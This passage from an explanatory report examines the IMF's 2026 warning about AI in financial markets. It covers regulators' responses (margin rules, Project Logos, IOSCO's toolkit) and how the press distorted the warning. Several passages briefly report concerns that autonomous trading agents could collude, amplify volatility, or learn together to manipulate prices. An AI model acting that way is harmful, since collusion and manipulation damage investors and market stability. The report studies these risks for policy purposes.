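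The drawback is an extra $1.5m tied up on every calm day. IMF staff called for work on how strongly margin models respond to volatility, whether initial margins are high enough in calm times, and whether firms are ready for large margin calls.

Identifying large traders would help supervisors see who is selling. A fund that splits a $400m sale among four brokers may look like four sellers of $100m each. The staff wanted each large trader to have a unique identifier and report its activities to its broker, so that authorities could link its trades across brokers. This would identify one huge seller, but might miss a hundred smaller funds whose models prompt them to sell at the same time.

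For over-the-counter markets, the IMF's list includes more detailed trade reports, incentives for market makers to keep trading and wider use of clearinghouses. As a last resort, central banks could lend to the banks that make these markets. The loans would give those banks cash to keep buying but wouldn't oblige them to.

### What authorities have done

The Bank of England has been working on several of the tasks in the July post. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee named greater use of AI in markets as one of four areas to watch. A parliamentary committee later criticised the Bank for a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit to a separate one for AI. The Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios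 for use in its broader tests.

By October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

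The closest thing to an official test of AI trading is *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation that BIS launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It compares portfolio managers built on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. Researchers want to learn how the language models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Breeden said the project could also explore whether to build public goals into trading agents' instructions, and whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI causes a meltdown. The simulation could help central banks design a stress test, but it can't show whether any particular bank or fund would survive one.

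The European Central Bank's recent work on AI investors has mainly been research, including a working paper in May 2026. ESMA provided practical guidance, issuing a briefing in February 2026 to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading, according to ICMA's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker*.

The Financial Stability Board advised authorities in October 2025 on how to monitor AI adoption, and in June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members are the world's market regulators, published a supervisory toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit covers every kind of AI system, including agentic ones, but Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that it is not binding.

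Lim and colleagues describe cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought over "AI washing", in which firms lure investors with false claims about their use of AI. These cases protect investors from deception, but they don't address funds that really use AI and all sell at the same time.

By the time of the technical note, most authorities had gone no further than talking to firms and explaining existing rules. Lim and colleagues reviewed 33 market authorities and found that 67% had consulted firms about AI and 61% had clarified how their rules applied, but only 3% had taken enforcement action. Thailand has gone further, with rules that cover trading in general. Its 2024 reforms included limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) and compulsory reports on trading strategies. Thai brokers must also cap orders at 25 a second.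 The cap slows a single runaway program, but a thousand funds could still each send one sell order.

### Firms outside central banks' reach

Most of the tasks in the July post depend on information that hedge funds and trading firms may not have to give a central bank. Breeden told Parliament that the Bank of England meets firms outside its remit to ask about their use of AI, but it relies on their cooperation. Stricter rules for banks could also push more AI trading towards these firms.

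The 2024 list has an advantage over the July post here. A circuit breaker stops a hedge fund's orders as well as a bank's, and margin rules cover the fund's cleared trades whether or not a central bank supervises it. Neither tool requires anyone to know what AI the fund uses. Central banks can also ask the banks that lend to hedge funds how much they have lent and against what collateral. Mapping correlations through banks is much harder, because each bank sees only the business a fund does with it.

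### The cost of caution

A day after his Sintra speech, Adrian warned against too much regulation. He told MNI, a financial news service, that rules designed only around bad outcomes could stifle productivity gains, according to Pinol's *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*.

His own proposals impose a fairly small burden by this standard. A register of models takes some staff time, and a well-designed circuit breaker disrupts almost nothing on a calm day. Higher margin is a larger burden. At 5% interest, the extra $1.5m in the earlier example would cost the trader $75,000 a year for each $100m contract. Requiring a person to approve every order would be far more burdensome, because it would remove most of the speed that makes automated trading useful. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on human approval for everything that AI agents do.

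### Whether authorities can keep up

Danielsson and Uthemann think today's regulation is too slow for crises that could unfold in minutes. They want authorities to have their own AI systems, with direct links to those of private firms. An authority's system could query each firm's AI on how it would respond to a sudden shortage of cash, add up the responses and send the result back for another round. This is the same procedure as the stress test in which firms react to one another, but it could run continuously. In a crisis, the authority could use it to compare possible rescues.

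Firms would have an incentive to cheat, for example by answering that disaster will follow unless the central bank steps in. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest putting the same question to several firms and varying the wording, which would make cheating harder but not impossible. The system would also have few crises to learn from, since a typical rich country has a systemic crisis only once in 43 years. Authorities probably can't afford to build such systems alone, so the two economists expect partnerships with private companies. The authorities could then have the same blind spots as the firms they supervise.

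Another proposal is for central banks to promise help in advance, under rules that take effect automatically when markets come under stress. In the earlier example of two funds with the same bond, a fund that waited while the other sold had to accept 88 for a bond that would otherwise be worth 100. If the central bank had promised to lend against the bond, the waiting fund could have borrowed instead of selling. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever the other fund did, so neither would sell and the central bank might never have to lend.

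The promise is much more dangerous if the bond has really lost value. The central bank could then lend 95 against a bond worth 80, and funds might have borrowed too much because they expected the help. A person deciding case by case could refuse to lend, but might take hours to find out what the bond was worth.

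## How the financial press reported the warning

The July post got little press coverage. Searches in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Greek found three news reports and one reprint, but no story from a news agency such as Reuters or AFP. More coverage probably exists in other languages and behind paywalls. Even so, the response was small for the IMF's blog, since news outlets in Pakistan, South Africa, Britain and Argentina had covered a May post on cyberattacks.

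### Three reports and a reprint

The most specialised report was Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times*. General readers in Brazil could find Correio do Povo's *FMI cobra supervisão estrita e cooperação internacional de bancos centrais*, and those in Greece The Paper's *Καμπανάκι ΔΝΤ στις τράπεζες για συστημικούς κινδύνους από την ΑΙ, προετοιμαστείτε*. The reprint was on interest.co.nz. The headlines and the summaries beneath them, which are all that many readers see, compare as follows:

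| Outlet | Headline, in English | Wording of the danger | Source of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Banking | AI policies must "catch up" with times | Instability "may be" harder to manage | Adrian |
| Correio do Povo | IMF demands strict supervision and cooperation from central banks | Central banks must watch for operational failures and cyberattacks | "The Fund" |
| The Paper | IMF alarm bell to banks over systemic risks from AI | AI "creates" new pockets of systemic risk | The IMF |
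| interest.co.nz | The IMF says stronger oversight is needed | Adrian's own | "The IMF" in the headline, Adrian in the byline |

Central Banking based its headline on Adrian's sentence "Policies need to catch up." In the post, that sentence introduces a paragraph about markets, in which he asks for closer monitoring and better stress tests. Central Banking applied it to central banks' AI policies in general and described them as behind the curve. Adrian is less critical elsewhere in the post, where he credits several authorities with extending their rules to cloud and AI suppliers. The first passage Central Banking quoted is about how hard it is to explain an AI strategy's behaviour under stress. Readers without a subscription can't read past that passage, so they miss the discussion of herding and flash crashes.

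Correio do Povo's summary put credit ahead of capital markets, although Adrian wrote far less about credit. It also described the supervision he wanted as "strict", when he had asked for stronger oversight. The Paper directed its warning at banks, but Adrian was writing for central banks and supervisors.

None of the three news reports mentions better liquidity, cheaper trading or fraud detection in its headline or summary. The Paper comes closest, saying that AI speeds up decisions and transactions. Omitting these benefits is forgivable in a few lines about a warning, but it leaves out half of Adrian's argument.

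All three headlines and summaries also omit the phrase "evolutionary rather than disruptive". This omission is more serious because the phrase is Adrian's only judgment of how large AI's effect on markets has been so far. Without it, a reader can't easily tell whether he is describing damage AI has already done or damage it might do.

Like the journalists, the IMF omitted qualifications when it published the post as a list of bullet points. The list keeps the benefits but leaves out "evolutionary rather than disruptive" and Adrian's concession that herding is not new. In the full text, Adrian introduces the claim about fast-trading funds with "IMF analysis shows", without specifying which analysis, but the list gives no source for the claim.

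The reports differ most in how certain they make the danger look. Central Banking kept Adrian's word "may", while The Paper wrote that AI "creates" new pockets of systemic risk, as if this were already happening. That wording is partly defensible, because Adrian treats dependence on a few suppliers as an existing weakness. It is much less defensible for trading, given how little money AI-driven funds were known to manage.

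The Brazilian and Greek summaries also attribute the warning to the IMF as an institution, although the post is a signed article. Neither mentions a new study, though the post's phrase "IMF analysis shows" suggests new research. IMF staff had already written in 2024 that AI may increase turnover and make asset prices move together more. They described most uses of AI at the time as an extension of existing trends, and considered bigger changes a medium- to long-term concern.

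Readers may also see the post summarized as a warning about algorithmic trading, credit assessment and risk management. None of the four headlines describes it that way, but Adrian's first sentence could suggest that summary because it is about how firms "price risk, allocate credit, and respond to stress". The post does cover these topics, but the summary misrepresents their emphasis. The post never uses the word "algorithmic" and barely discusses firms' own risk management. The summary also omits cyberattacks and shared suppliers, each of which has its own section.

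In August, International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026) discussed the same theme as Adrian's post, but its summary mentions neither him nor the IMF, so it may not be coverage of the post.

### The IMF's other warnings about AI in 2026

Readers could easily confuse the July post with other IMF warnings, because officials raised at least three different dangers during the year:

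| Date in 2026 | Who gave the warning | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 April | Kristalina Georgieva, then Adrian | Cyberattacks that use AI |
| 7 May | Senior officials, on the IMF Blog | Cyberattacks that use AI |
| 12 June | Georgieva | Cyberattacks, and an AI boom that ends in a bust |
| 30 June | Adrian, at Sintra | The price and debts of AI companies, and AI used inside finance |
| 23 July | Adrian, on the IMF Blog | AI used inside finance |
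| 13 October | Global Financial Stability Report | A fall in AI shares, higher bond yields and cyberattacks |
| 15 October | Georgieva | Borrowing by AI companies, falling share prices and cyberattacks |

These dangers have different triggers. A cyberattack begins when someone breaks into a bank or a payment system, and an AI bust begins when AI companies earn less than investors expected. Herding by AI traders can begin with any piece of bad news, even if every program works as designed.

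Headlines often don't specify which AI risk the IMF is warning about. In April, 360 Mozambique's *IMF Warns Global Monetary System “Not Prepared” for Artificial Intelligence Risks* reported a warning from Georgieva about cyber security, which came just after US regulators held emergency talks with big banks about a new Anthropic model. Two days later, Adrian urged governments to "stay at the frontier" of the threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). He too was talking largely about cyber security, which neither headline mentions.

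The May post received far more attention than the July one. El Cronista, an Argentine business daily, ran a Financial Times story about it in Spanish under the headline *El FMI alerta que la IA podría ocasionar un shock sistémico*. The most likely reason for the extra attention is that Anthropic's Mythos model was already in the news, so reporters could connect the IMF's argument to a product and an event. Adrian's July post included no new product, number or incident.

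Some of the May coverage also made an IMF blog post sound more authoritative than it was. PYMNTS's *IMF Recommends New Resilience Standards to Counter AI Cyberattacks* correctly described it as a blog post, as did Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*, which credited it to senior IMF officials. But Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) and eNCA's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* called it "a new report" and referred to "the study's authors". The two articles share whole sentences, so the label probably came from a common source, and other outlets may have repeated it.

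Those two headlines changed the meaning of "inevitable". City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* quoted the IMF as saying that "defences will inevitably be breached", meaning that some attacks will get through. This did not imply that a threat to the whole financial system was inevitable. City AM kept the "could" in its headline and, further down, reported the IMF's view that AI could be one of the financial sector's best defences.

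By June, IMF officials were themselves mixing different AI dangers in their warnings. Stan (2026), in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, reported Georgieva's 12 June warning that models like Mythos could be used to destroy the financial system and that the AI boom could turn into a bust.

### Two dangers in one Reuters story

At Sintra on 30 June, Adrian first asked whether the rapid rise in the value of AI companies was a source of systemic risk and then, as a separate question, how AI was changing the business of finance. Reuters covered both in a single story the next day, along with cyberattacks and unemployment.

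The Reuters story, as The Star published it in Malaysia, has a passage headed "Inflating bubbles". It first reports that the economist Itay Goldstein told the forum trading algorithms could learn to manipulate prices together, "creating bubbles leading to crashes". This goes beyond the collusion in his paper with Dou and Ji, in which the algorithms earn more by holding back. Reuters then discussed "one potential bubble AI is already creating", the high price of AI shares, and compared it with the British railway mania of the 1840s.

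The word "bubble" therefore refers to two different things within a few paragraphs. In Goldstein's sense, software pushes up the price of an asset, which may have nothing to do with AI. In the other sense, investors pay too much for AI companies, which can happen without any trading software. A supervisor would look for the first kind in order records and the second in company profits and debts. A reader who confused the two might take a fall in AI shares as proof that trading algorithms had caused it.

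The dangers can combine, however. A sudden fall in AI shares could make many AI-run funds sell at once, and their selling would deepen the fall.

The story reached a much wider audience than the July post. Kitco also ran it as *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), and Forbes México ran it in Spanish as *Esperanzas y temores sobre la IA dominan reunión de bancos centrales* (2026). Many more people probably learned of Adrian's views on AI from his "black box" remark about lending than from the article he wrote three weeks later.

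What readers learned about the warning depended on the outlet. ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* covered the same forum and quoted Adrian on debt. He was most worried that both the companies building AI and the investors buying their shares and bonds were using borrowed money. In Pinol's interview for MNI, published on the same day as the Reuters story, Adrian warned against too much regulation. All three reports are compatible with his speech and the July post, but none of them alone gives a clear idea of what worried him about AI trading.

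### What happened to the herding theme

In their IMF Blog summary of the October Global Financial Stability Report, Vamvakidis and Wu listed three main risks: a market correction driven by AI, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. Herding by AI traders is not on the list, and only cyberattacks overlap with the July post.

News agencies kept to the same list. 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report for China's Xinhua agency, added the IMF's qualification that the three risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves, but could do so if weaknesses in the system amplified them. Adrian's July argument was similar but named different amplifiers. For a fall in AI shares, 耿 and 刘 named rising debt and concentrated holdings, and did not mention software that makes similar trades. The remedies they listed also concerned debt, hard-to-sell assets and cyber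 defence.

The headline of *FMI* (2026), the Portuguese version of a Reuters story on the Brazilian site InfoMoney, made the warning sound more certain than it was. The IMF had called the three risks "plausible" catalysts in the near term, but the headline described an AI slowdown and higher yields as "imminent" risks.

The October list covers events that could start trouble soon, whereas herding worsens trouble that something else has started, so the omission of herding doesn't mean the IMF had changed its mind. But the list does show that the IMF considered other dangers more pressing than herding, which is at the centre of Adrian's passage on markets.

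Georgieva's article two days later, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), had a similar emphasis and discussed the financial risk from AI mainly in terms of investments in it. She wrote that the share of highly rated corporate bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She also described a severe case in which falling share prices spread through indebted AI companies that finance one another, causing losses for investors around the world.

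Headlines from these months could still mislead readers looking for news of the July warning. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) sounds like a story about trading but covers investment, debt and profits. In November, Rizhok's *МВФ попередив про ризики для центральних банків через можливе уповільнення зростання ШІ* (2026) told Ukrainian readers that the IMF had warned central banks that economic growth could weaken if the AI investment boom slowed, which is a problem more for interest-rate policy than for market supervision.

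*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank, also discussed AI's use in finance on 18 November. Eight days later, Adrian gave an interview to Jeffery (2026), *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*. Its summary lists government finances, debt and geopolitics first, then AI together with tokenisation, the practice of recording assets as digital tokens.

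Georgieva also mentioned herding in her 3 December speech at the conference with China's central bank. According to Yicai, she said the AI investment boom was undoubtedly increasing vulnerabilities as well as growth. She listed rising debt, concentration, circular financing, possibly excessive share prices, and operational risks such as cyber threats and market herding set off by AI agents.

The mention was brief, and Yicai led with monetary policy in both its headline and its account. It still matters because the head of the IMF was repeating in her own name a concern Adrian had raised in a signed article. She also attributed the herding to AI agents, a term Adrian did not use in July, when he wrote about AI-based funds and models. Fund data from 2024 and earlier can reveal very little about such agents, so the laboratory experiments are more relevant to her version of the warning.

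Herding is an odd fit for operational risk, which usually means losses from failed systems, human error or outside events such as a break-in. The wording is Yicai's Chinese paraphrase, so the grouping may be looser than Georgieva's own. If central banks did treat herding as an operational problem, they might look for faulty software and miss herding among programs that were working properly. Yicai reported that her requests to central banks were broader. She wanted better supervisory data, faster investment in cyber defence and close monitoring of financial exposures, and she asked whether existing tools, such as banks' capital requirements, were strong enough and covered enough of the system.
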